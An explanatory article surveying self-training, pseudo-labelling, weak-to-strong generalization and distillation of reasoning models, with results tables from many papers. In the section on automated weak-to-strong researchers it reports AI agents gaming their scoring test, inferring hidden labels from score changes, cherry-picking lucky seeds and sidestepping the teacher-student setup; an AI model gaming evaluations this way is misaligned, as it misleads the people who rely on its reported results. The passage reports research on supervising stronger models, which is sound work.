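The final student trained on 81 million more photographs than the first teacher, had seven times as many parameters, used far more computation and came at the end of three rounds. In the experiments with one round and equal sizes, the student still had the additional images and computation. Training L2 with 14 unlabelled images per labelled one took six days on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores. Xie and colleagues did not train a network on labelled images alone with the same amount of computation, though with only 1.3 million images it might have overfitted.

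A second Google team came closer to isolating the images. Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, worked on COCO, a task in which a network must draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. Their teacher and student had the same architecture, and they trained every model until further training stopped helping. Computation on the labelled images was therefore not what held the teacher back. The unlabelled pool was ImageNet with its labels removed. For comparison, they also used ImageNet in the usual way, by first training a network to predict its human labels and then fine-tuning that network on COCO. Scores are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100:

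| Share of COCO labels used | COCO labels only | Pretraining on ImageNet labels | Self-training on ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |

Self-training helped at every dataset size, though it helped less as the number of true labels grew. When all the COCO labels were used, pretraining on ImageNet's human labels made the detector worse, while training on the teacher's pseudo-labels for the same photographs made it better. Zoph and colleagues think the pseudo-labels helped because they fit the task. The teacher marks where each COCO object is, whereas an ImageNet label names what is in the picture.

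The result was similar on PASCAL, where the task is to outline objects. About 1,500 photographs had careful human labels and another 9,000 had sloppier ones. With strong image alterations, training on the careful labels alone gave an overlap score of 85.2. Adding the sloppier human labels lowered the score to 84.8, but replacing those with the teacher's labels raised it to 86.7. So pseudo-labels can help a student more than human labels do when the teacher is more consistent than the available annotators.

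The price was computation. Fine-tuning a pretrained network was 1.3 to 8 times faster than self-training.

### When the teacher's mistakes spread

A student that trains on wrong pseudo-labels may become more confident in them, and then pass them on when it becomes a teacher. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this problem, called confirmation bias, in networks that relabelled their own training images after every pass. With 4,000 labelled images, the simplest version had an error of 11.40% on CIFAR-10 and 48.54% on CIFAR-100. They then used mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, with the two labels blended in the same proportion. Mixup makes the network's predictions less confident, and it cut the errors to 7.16% and 41.80%.

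With only 500 labels for CIFAR-10, the error with mixup was still 32.10%. A batch of 100 images contained about one true label on average, so the network trained almost entirely on its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues improved the result by requiring a minimum number of truly labelled images in each batch. Noisy Student limits the problem by finishing the teacher's training on true labels before the teacher labels any images.

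Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, let the teacher learn from the student's results. Teacher and student train together in alternating steps. The student first adjusts its weights θ_S to fit the teacher's pseudo-labels:

θ_S′ = θ_S − η ∇L_u(θ_T, θ_S)

where θ_T stands for the teacher's weights, η for the step size and L_u for the imitation loss on unlabelled images. The teacher then adjusts θ_T to reduce L_l(θ_S′), the updated student's loss on images with true labels. If a batch of pseudo-labels made the student worse on those images, the teacher becomes less likely to produce such labels again.

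An illustrative experiment used 2,000 points, six of them labelled, in two crescent-shaped clusters. A network trained on the six labels learned the wrong boundary, and a student trained on that network's pseudo-labels misclassified half the points. With feedback, the student usually learned the right boundary.

On ImageNet, an L2 student trained this way reached 90.2%, compared with 88.4% for Noisy Student with the same network design and the same 130 million images. For ResNet-50, a much smaller network, the scores were 83.2% and 78.9%. Feedback may not account for the whole difference, because the teacher also trained on true labels and with a second semi-supervised method, the L2 images had a slightly higher resolution, and training took 11 days on 2,048 TPU cores. The method also differs from ordinary distillation because true labels shape the pseudo-labels throughout, although the student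 trains only on pseudo-labels until a final fine-tuning.

### Self-training in 2025 and 2026

Few vision projects now start from random weights. Most start from foundation models, which are already pretrained on millions or billions of images, so unlabelled data has less to add. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, with two methods that each train only a small number of weights. One round of plain self-training raised average accuracy across 12 settings with few labels by about a point in two of the four combinations of model and method, and lowered it by 1.0 and 3.1 points in the other two. Pooling the pseudo-labels of all four combinations worked much better, with students averaging 60.5 to 61.5%, against 51.6 to 56.0% for fine-tuning on labels alone. Much of that gain may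 have come from each student learning from the other pretrained model as well as its own.

Researchers now commonly adapt a foundation model to a task and have it label images for a small student. In *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026), for example, SAM 3 trains on the available labels and then labels the remaining images once. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results for a model trained only on a teacher's labels to estimate distances from a single photograph.

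Small students can still beat large teachers. In *Training a Student Expert via Semi-Supervised Foundation Model Distillation*, Taghavi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 52 million parameters to outline objects in street scenes. The student scored 33.9, and its teacher, with 568 million parameters, scored 30.5. The student learned from both true labels and the teacher's labels, and half of its lead appeared only in a final stage of training on true labels alone.

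Stronger teachers have also made wrong labels harder to filter out. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) describes a DINOv2-based teacher so confident that the usual threshold lets through nearly every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones. In *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026), a project to detect marine animals, pseudo-labels reinforced the teacher's systematic errors, and the developers decided it was safer to keep the original detector than to train a student.

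Pseudo-labelling is standard in speech recognition. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on about 40 million hours of pseudo-labelled speech. For a later system, the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists three older recognisers among the sources of its transcripts. Tencent's *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) combines the transcripts of several recognisers by a vote. After filtering and balancing, half of the data produced a better model than the full set had. Tencent also repeats the teacher-student cycle during fine-tuning, using the best model from each round to transcribe speech for the next. With this many teachers, a test of whether the student outperforms its teacher would first have to specify which teacher to compare it with.

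Very noisy recordings remain difficult. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, found that the confidence scores of two leading recognisers did not separate good transcripts of police radio from bad. Using a language model to discard implausible transcripts made the training data considerably more accurate, but still far less accurate than an ideal filter would have.

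## Strong models trained by weaker ones

Burns and colleagues trained strong students on labels from much weaker teachers instead of ground-truth labels. In the most extreme case, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, learned a task from labels produced by a model about as capable as GPT-2, which the company released in 2019.

Researchers train strong models with weaker ones to study a problem that people may face with future AI systems. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by having people rate its answers. This stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad, for example when a model writes a million lines of code. In the experiments, a weak model teaching a strong one stands in for a person supervising a more capable machine. The student might learn the task that the teacher was attempting, or it might learn the teacher's mistakes.

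### The design and its yardstick

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models:

1. The teacher is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on correct labels for half of the data.
2. The student is a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the labels that the teacher gives to the other half.
3. A second copy of the larger model is fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have reached with a perfect teacher.

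The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 74%, the student has recovered 14 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.70. When the ceiling is above the teacher's score, a PGR above zero means that the student beat its teacher, and a PGR below one means that the same model would have scored higher if trained on correct labels. Here the student is 6 points below the ceiling, a shortfall that wouldn't show up in a test of whether the student exceeds its teacher.

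Because PGR is a ratio, a student with a bigger lead can have a lower PGR. In one experiment, AlexNet, the old image network, labelled ImageNet photographs for two much better networks. Burns and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of each student. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Student | AlexNet teacher | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
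| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

The second student's lead over the teacher was almost twice as large, but it had much further to go.

### Language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tasks converted to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best next move. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest to the problem that motivated the work.

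| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels | As the student gets larger | What raised the PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even for the widest gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | A confidence term in the loss |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 for some narrow gaps | Falls | Intermediate teachers |
| Human preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Changes little | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

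Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but when predicting human preferences they closed only a small part of the gap between their teachers and strong models trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They left open why students did so much better on the language tasks.

In chess, a student learned little from a much smaller teacher but a good deal from a slightly smaller one. Burns and colleagues therefore had the smallest model teach a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised the final student's chess score, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all at predicting human preferences.

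On the task of predicting which answers people prefer, the student did better when it was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing the preferences. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training.

### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement came from changing the loss so that the student could keep its own opinion. Write t for the teacher's label, s for the student's prediction, ŝ for that prediction rounded to a firm yes or no, and ℓ for the cross-entropy, with the target first. The new loss is

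L = (1 − α) ℓ(t, s) + α ℓ(ŝ, s)

which is the same as training on a single blended target, (1 − α)t + αŝ. Suppose an answer is right, the teacher gives it a probability of only 0.3, and the student gives it 0.8. Plain imitation pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student stays where it is. The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the student learns what the task is before its own views begin to count.

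With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80. When the student was only slightly stronger than its teacher, the loss had little effect or made performance worse. It reinforces confident mistakes as readily as confident correct answers, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. It also relies on knowing how common each answer is, because Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as a yes.

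### Which of the teacher's mistakes the student picks up

With unlimited data, a student that fitted its teacher's labels exactly would have a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments were moving toward that result. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping each language-task student when its true accuracy peaked would have added 0.15 to PGR, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training too long on a weak teacher's labels.

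Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, despite having more capacity to copy. Burns and colleagues suspect that a large pretrained model finds a small one's mistakes hard to reproduce from limited data. To make copying easy, they added a sentence stating the teacher's label to every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it. This matters for their analogy because a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

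They also made artificial sets of labels that were all as accurate as a given weak model's but wrong in different places. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest questions, the student soon learned the pattern and reproduced it. Results varied widely between label sets of identical accuracy.

The most accurate teacher does not always produce the best student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this for linear students, which can represent only some patterns. Such a student learns the teacher's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In the paper's example, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These numbers fit if the teacher's error has two parts, of 4 and 1, and the student would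 have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 1 + 2 = 3 if it filters out the larger part, and 4 + 2 = 6, worse than its teacher's, if it filters out the smaller part.

Li and Cai also prove that one cannot in general identify the best teacher for a given student from unlabelled data alone, though a modest number of correct labels is enough. Their experiments are all simulations. In one, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34 when the errors were structured.

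The kind of error matters in other theoretical work too. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, if the teacher's model leaves out information the student could have learned, the student discards it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds larger gains when teacher and student are less alike.

### How much the student already knew

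Burns and colleagues point out that the results may be too optimistic if weak labels only elicit what a student learned in pretraining. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained science questions like those in the tests, with human-level answers. A superhuman model would have no superhuman text to learn from, so its best abilities might be harder to elicit.

Some of their results fit this explanation. The largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks with five worked examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning, so they already had the knowledge and could easily use it. In another test, fine-tuning the whole model on the teacher's flawed labels made the right answers easier to extract from its final internal layer. A linear classifier trained on correct labels predicted the answers from that layer with 72% accuracy before the fine-tuning, and a new classifier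 of the same kind reached 78% afterward. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels instead gave 82%.

The AlexNet experiment partly addresses the objection. Its students were pretrained on unlabeled images, so they had never been shown the classes, and they still beat their teacher by 4 to 8 points. However, their ability to tell objects apart still came from pretraining, not from AlexNet.

The chess models had also seen many games in pretraining. Almost every student in the study outperformed its teacher, but some large students trained by much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

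### Automated researchers raise the score

By 2026, AI agents could do this kind of research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose methods, run experiments and share findings. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

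Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tuned known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the test that scored them, so they probably overfit to it somewhat.

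The agents exploited the test in other ways too. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next. On a separate task of checking computer programs, agents ran the programs, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and concluded that methods found by agents need testing on entirely new datasets.

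Two of the methods were also tested on new tasks. The best method worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it depends heavily on the answers the student gives before training, which were much worse for code.

Many of the agents' methods rely on the student's knowledge in this way. One method, which achieved a PGR of 0.93, searches inside the student for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones, without using labels. The search doesn't identify which end of the direction is "better", so the method picks the end that matches the teacher's labels on most examples. The teacher's labels also help to choose and weight the training data, but much of the information comes from the student.

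Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and combines that estimate with the student's own prediction to make a new label. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On production data, the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped, but they haven't shown this.

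### Choosing which labels to trust

A simpler approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about, and found that this stopped helping once the labels were 70 to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead trains a small network, the trust function, that takes the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The network is trained on questions with known answers and then applied to new questions, where the student trains on the labels with the highest estimated probabilities.

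The table compares students trained on the same number of examples in each row. All scores are percentages.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
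| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the first three rows, trusted labels were nearly as good as correct ones, but those students had beaten their teachers by a wide margin before any training. The untrained OLMo2-13B had a PGR of 0.81 on general knowledge, and unfiltered labels raised it only to 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the student's starting point. By that measure, unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and trusted labels 96%. Comparing PGRs between studies therefore requires knowing how well the students performed before training.

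The chess results are harder to interpret. Every untrained model scored zero under the test's format, so some of the gain may come from learning that format. The larger Qwen student also did better on trusted labels than on correct ones, so the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit, only the result of training on one set of correctly labelled examples. The trust function tends to select easier puzzles, but a control group with the same mix of difficulty scored only 35.9%, so easier puzzles alone don't explain the result. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. A small part came from the labels, since a chess engine often rated the teacher's "wrong" move above the official one.

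The OLMo chess student remained 13 points below its ceiling, the score it would have reached with correct labels. That gap was much larger than the other chess student's, even though the OLMo student had the more accurate teacher.

Trust filtering also made it worthwhile to use students as teachers. Starting from a chess model with 0.6 billion parameters, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a series of larger models, each taught by the one before. The last, with 14 billion parameters, scored 48.2%. The same model scored 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly, and 40.0% when trained on correct labels. Without filtering, the chain raised the score only from 38.1% to 39.1%. Chains of identical models had stopped improving after a round or two, but here each student was larger than its teacher. The chain also kept drawing on correct labels through the trust functions, which had learned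 from labelled puzzles of the same kind.

In mathematics, the teacher's accuracy hardly mattered. Three teachers that solved about 4%, 11% and 19% of the competition problems each labelled training problems for the same 8-billion-parameter student. With trusted labels, the student reached 26.6%, 27.9% and 27.4% respectively. These differences are too small to rank the teachers.

Developers can also use disagreement between teacher and student to filter training data. *SwS* (2025) removed the problems on which the two consistently disagreed, then trained the student on the teacher's labels for the rest. The student improved, even though it was generally better at mathematics than the teacher.

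### Passing on a change instead of answers

Yes-or-no labels and chess moves carry little of the teacher's own manner. A full written answer carries much more, and imitating a weak model's answers can do real damage. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports experiments with two students that were already capable chatbots. Their teachers were smaller models with about 3 billion parameters. Scores are average win rates on two tests of chatbot answers, in per cent:

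| Training | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama3-8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Answers from the original weak model | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Weak model's answers, with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Answers from the weak model after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive answers, then preference training | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Each student lost about 12 points by copying the original weak model. The Qwen student fell to roughly its teacher's level, and the Llama student ended well below its teacher, which scored 21.8%. Accuracy on general tests of knowledge and mathematics also fell by up to 5.6 points. The confidence loss that had worked well on yes-or-no questions hardly helped.

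The contrastive method uses the weak model twice, before and after it has been trained on people's preferences. To write an answer, it scores each plausible next word by

ln p_after − (1 − α) ln p_before

where the p's are the probabilities that the two versions give to the word. At α = 1, this is just the trained model's usual preference. At lower values, words that became more likely during training get extra credit, while words that both versions like anyway get less. The student trains on the resulting answers, and then learns to prefer them to its own. The Qwen student reached 52.7%, while its weak teacher, after ordinary preference training, scored 37.8%. What the student received was mainly the direction in which training had moved the weak model.

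Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply the same idea to distillation in which the student writes its own attempts. They build an artificial teacher from the raw scores z that three models give to each possible next token:

teacher = softmax(z_student + α (z_after − z_before))

Here softmax converts raw scores into probabilities, z_student comes from a frozen copy of the student, and the other two terms come from a weak model before and after training. In an invented example, the student scores two possible tokens, A and B, at 2.0 and 1.0, which gives A a probability of 73%. Training moved the weak model's scores from 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1.5, a change of −0.5 for A and +1.0 for B. With α = 1, the new scores are 1.5 and 2.0, which gives B a probability of 62%. If training had not changed the weak model's scores, the student's preference would have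 stayed the same, even where the weak model was wrong.

For their main test, Yu and colleagues took a model with 4 billion parameters that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, had made good at mathematics. The student had 8 billion parameters and no such training. Averages are in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
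| Trained 4B teacher for that subject | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student, trained on the change | 51.8 | 60.9 |

The student passed its teacher in mathematics only when it learned from the change, and in code it stayed slightly below its teacher either way. The teacher was "weak" only in size, since it solved nearly three times as many mathematics problems as the untrained student. The student's score rose 35 points but finished only 3 points above the teacher's, so most of the gain was ability the teacher already had. The main comparison also leaves out an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how the student compares with a strong model trained directly.

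The student scored 26.3% on an instruction-following test before distillation. Ordinary distillation from the mathematics teacher lowered its score to 25.9%, while the new method raised it to 27.0%.

Yu and colleagues also found a gain when every source was weaker than the student. They used two untrained models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which scored 14.9% and 1.7% in mathematics. Pushing the student further in the direction from the smaller model to the larger one raised its mathematics score from 17.0% to 23.0%.

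*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strong model's weights fixed and trains a small model instead. During training, the small model takes turns with a frozen copy of itself to write out the reasoning for a problem, and the copy gives the final answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the small model when that answer is right, so it learns to write reasoning that helps a partner. After training, a stronger model replaces the copy. The two models exchange only text, so they can come from different model families.

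On 96 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the model Inkling solved 78.1% alone at its best setting and 81.6% with help from a smaller related model. The same helper raised Kimi K2.6's score by 11.5 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra's by 5 to 18. Some of the gain for these two may come from the procedure, which forced the paired models to answer when they reached their length limit, while the models working alone had to finish without prompting.

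Help from a weaker model lowered the student's accuracy when the helper had not been trained to help. In a smaller experiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 96.9% of mathematics problems alone and 93.0% with an untrained helper. With a helper trained to solve problems by itself, it solved 89.8%, even though that helper was better at mathematics than the untrained one. With the Allspark helper, it solved 96.1%, about the same as alone.

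## Language models trained on another model's reasoning

Developers usually distil from a strong model to a weaker one. Modern language models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer, often at great length, and a smaller model can train on that text. The student can then imitate every intermediate step, including where the teacher checks its work and changes course. Students trained this way often improve greatly, but most still perform well below their teachers.

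### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in 2025 with R1, a model of 671 billion parameters. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It also trained six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families, as follows:

1. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming.
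2. DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions. Fixed rules checked most of the answers, and another model compared the rest with reference answers. DeepSeek also removed solutions that were hard to read. About 600,000 remained.
3. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. It fine-tuned each small model on the whole set, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

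The loss for a problem x with the written solution y is

L = −Σₜ ln s(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where yₜ is the solution's t-th token, y₍<t₎ is everything before it, and s is the student's probability. This is ordinary training on text, with the teacher's text in place of a person's. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, point out that it is still a form of distillation, because solutions sampled from the teacher stand in for its full probability distribution. It needs only the teacher's text, so the two models can divide words into tokens differently. Many open projects, OpenThoughts among them, have since copied DeepSeek's recipe.

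Discarding wrong solutions gives the student something better than the teacher to imitate. Suppose the teacher solves a certain problem in 60% of its attempts. Every solution to that problem in the training set is correct, so a student that reproduced the training set perfectly would beat the teacher on it. Even so, none of the six students beat R1 on any of these tests:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
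|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama, 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen, 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen, 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama, 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen, 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen, 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |

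AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH-500 is an easier set of math problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and the last two columns measure programming. The students came closest to R1 on MATH-500, where their scores were near the maximum.

These are averages for a single attempt at each problem. If the 7B student makes 64 attempts and gives its most common answer, it scores 83.3% on AIME, which is above R1's single-attempt average of 79.8% but below the 86.7% that R1 scores with majority voting. Single runs are also misleading. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated AIME runs of the 14B student that range from 56.7% to 80.0%, and the highest of these is about equal to R1's average.

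It is also debatable whether R1 was the teacher. An earlier version wrote the reasoning examples, after only the first of R1's two main rounds of reinforcement learning. R1 itself is partly a student, because DeepSeek trained it on the same 800,000 examples as the student models before giving it the second round.

DeepSeek reports that the students outperformed the original chat versions of the same models. It also trained a 32B Qwen model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one.

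A later experiment gives the scores before and after training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics solutions from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The scores are average accuracy on four competitions, in per cent:

| Student | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 35.1 | 59.7 |

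The 4B student more than doubled its score and was still 25 points behind.

### What the student already had

A student may need very few solutions to learn from. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on fewer than 920 examples, and it outperformed both its original version and models trained by reinforcement learning alone. So few examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so they more likely show the student a way of working, such as trying several approaches and checking the result, that lets it use what it learned in pretraining. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) also suggests this. Distillation raised small students' average single-attempt scores, but never above the scores the same students reached before training when given dozens of attempts.

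Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to trace each sentence in distilled models' solutions to its source. They measured how probable each sentence was according to the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. If the teacher gave a sentence a much higher probability than the original student did, they attributed it to the teacher. If the teacher and the original student gave it similar probabilities but the distilled student gave it a different one, usually higher, they counted it as a habit that both models already had and that distillation had strengthened.

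These two kinds made up more than 70% of the sentences on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of a solution, where the model analyses the problem and plans its work. In LIMO-v2, a larger distilled model, the strengthened habits appeared more often in the later parts of correct solutions than of wrong ones, but in two smaller models they were more common in wrong solutions. These correlations don't show which sentences made an answer right, but they suggest that distillation both teaches new behaviour and elicits existing behaviour, and that elicitation can bring out bad habits as well as good ones.

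### Stronger teachers do not reliably make better students

The best available model is not always the best teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested 55 pairings of 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher wrote solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, three times over, and each student trained separately on each resulting set. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for eight of the teachers and four of the students, with four attempts per problem:

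| Teacher | Teacher's score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
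| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 30.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B scored a point higher than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but all five students scored 10 to 14 points lower when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning than on Qwen3-4B-Thinking's. The 3B student learned more from Qwen3-8B than from DeepSeek-R1, which is over 80 times as large. But being weaker doesn't in itself make a model a better teacher, since one of the two weakest teachers produced the worst results for every student.

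No student outperformed its teacher in any of the 55 pairings. Qwen3-14B came closest, scoring 2.2 points below Magistral-Small when trained by it. But eight of the other ten teachers produced a higher-scoring version of Qwen3-14B.

Yang, Lai and colleagues think that a good solution for teaching is unfamiliar to the student but not foreign to it. They measure this with two numbers for each token. Surprisal is −ln of the student's probability for the token. Rank is the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens. Their score for a solution is

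rank-surprisal ratio = (sum of ranks) / (sum of surprisals)

and lower is better. As an invented example, a token with a probability of 0.1 that is the student's second choice has a ratio of 2 / 2.30 = 0.87. The student wouldn't usually have written it, but it was a serious candidate. A token with a probability of 0.001 in fiftieth place has a ratio of 50 / 6.91 = 7.2. It is more surprising, but it has little to do with how the student writes.

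Across the teachers, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. Surprisal alone predicted those results less well. Of the six sets of solutions compared in detail, Magistral-Small's were the most familiar to Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B's were the least. Both produced worse students than Qwen3-8B's solutions, which were between them in familiarity.

A teacher's rank in such a study also depends on how developers use it. GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher in the pairing study, but Yan and colleagues used it to train DASD-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. They had a better starting point, a Qwen model that already followed instructions, and 448,000 training examples instead of 5,000. They also chose the examples more carefully, favouring text to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student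 a low one. Training began with the teacher's most predictable solutions, then moved on to more varied ones. In a final stage, the student began a solution and the teacher completed it from a random point.

More varied text helped the student even though it was harder to learn. With 50,000 mathematics solutions, sampling more randomly from the teacher raised the student's AIME 2025 score by 4.2 points. DASD-4B-Thinking outperformed some models with 32 billion parameters, but those were not its teachers.

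### When distillation does not help

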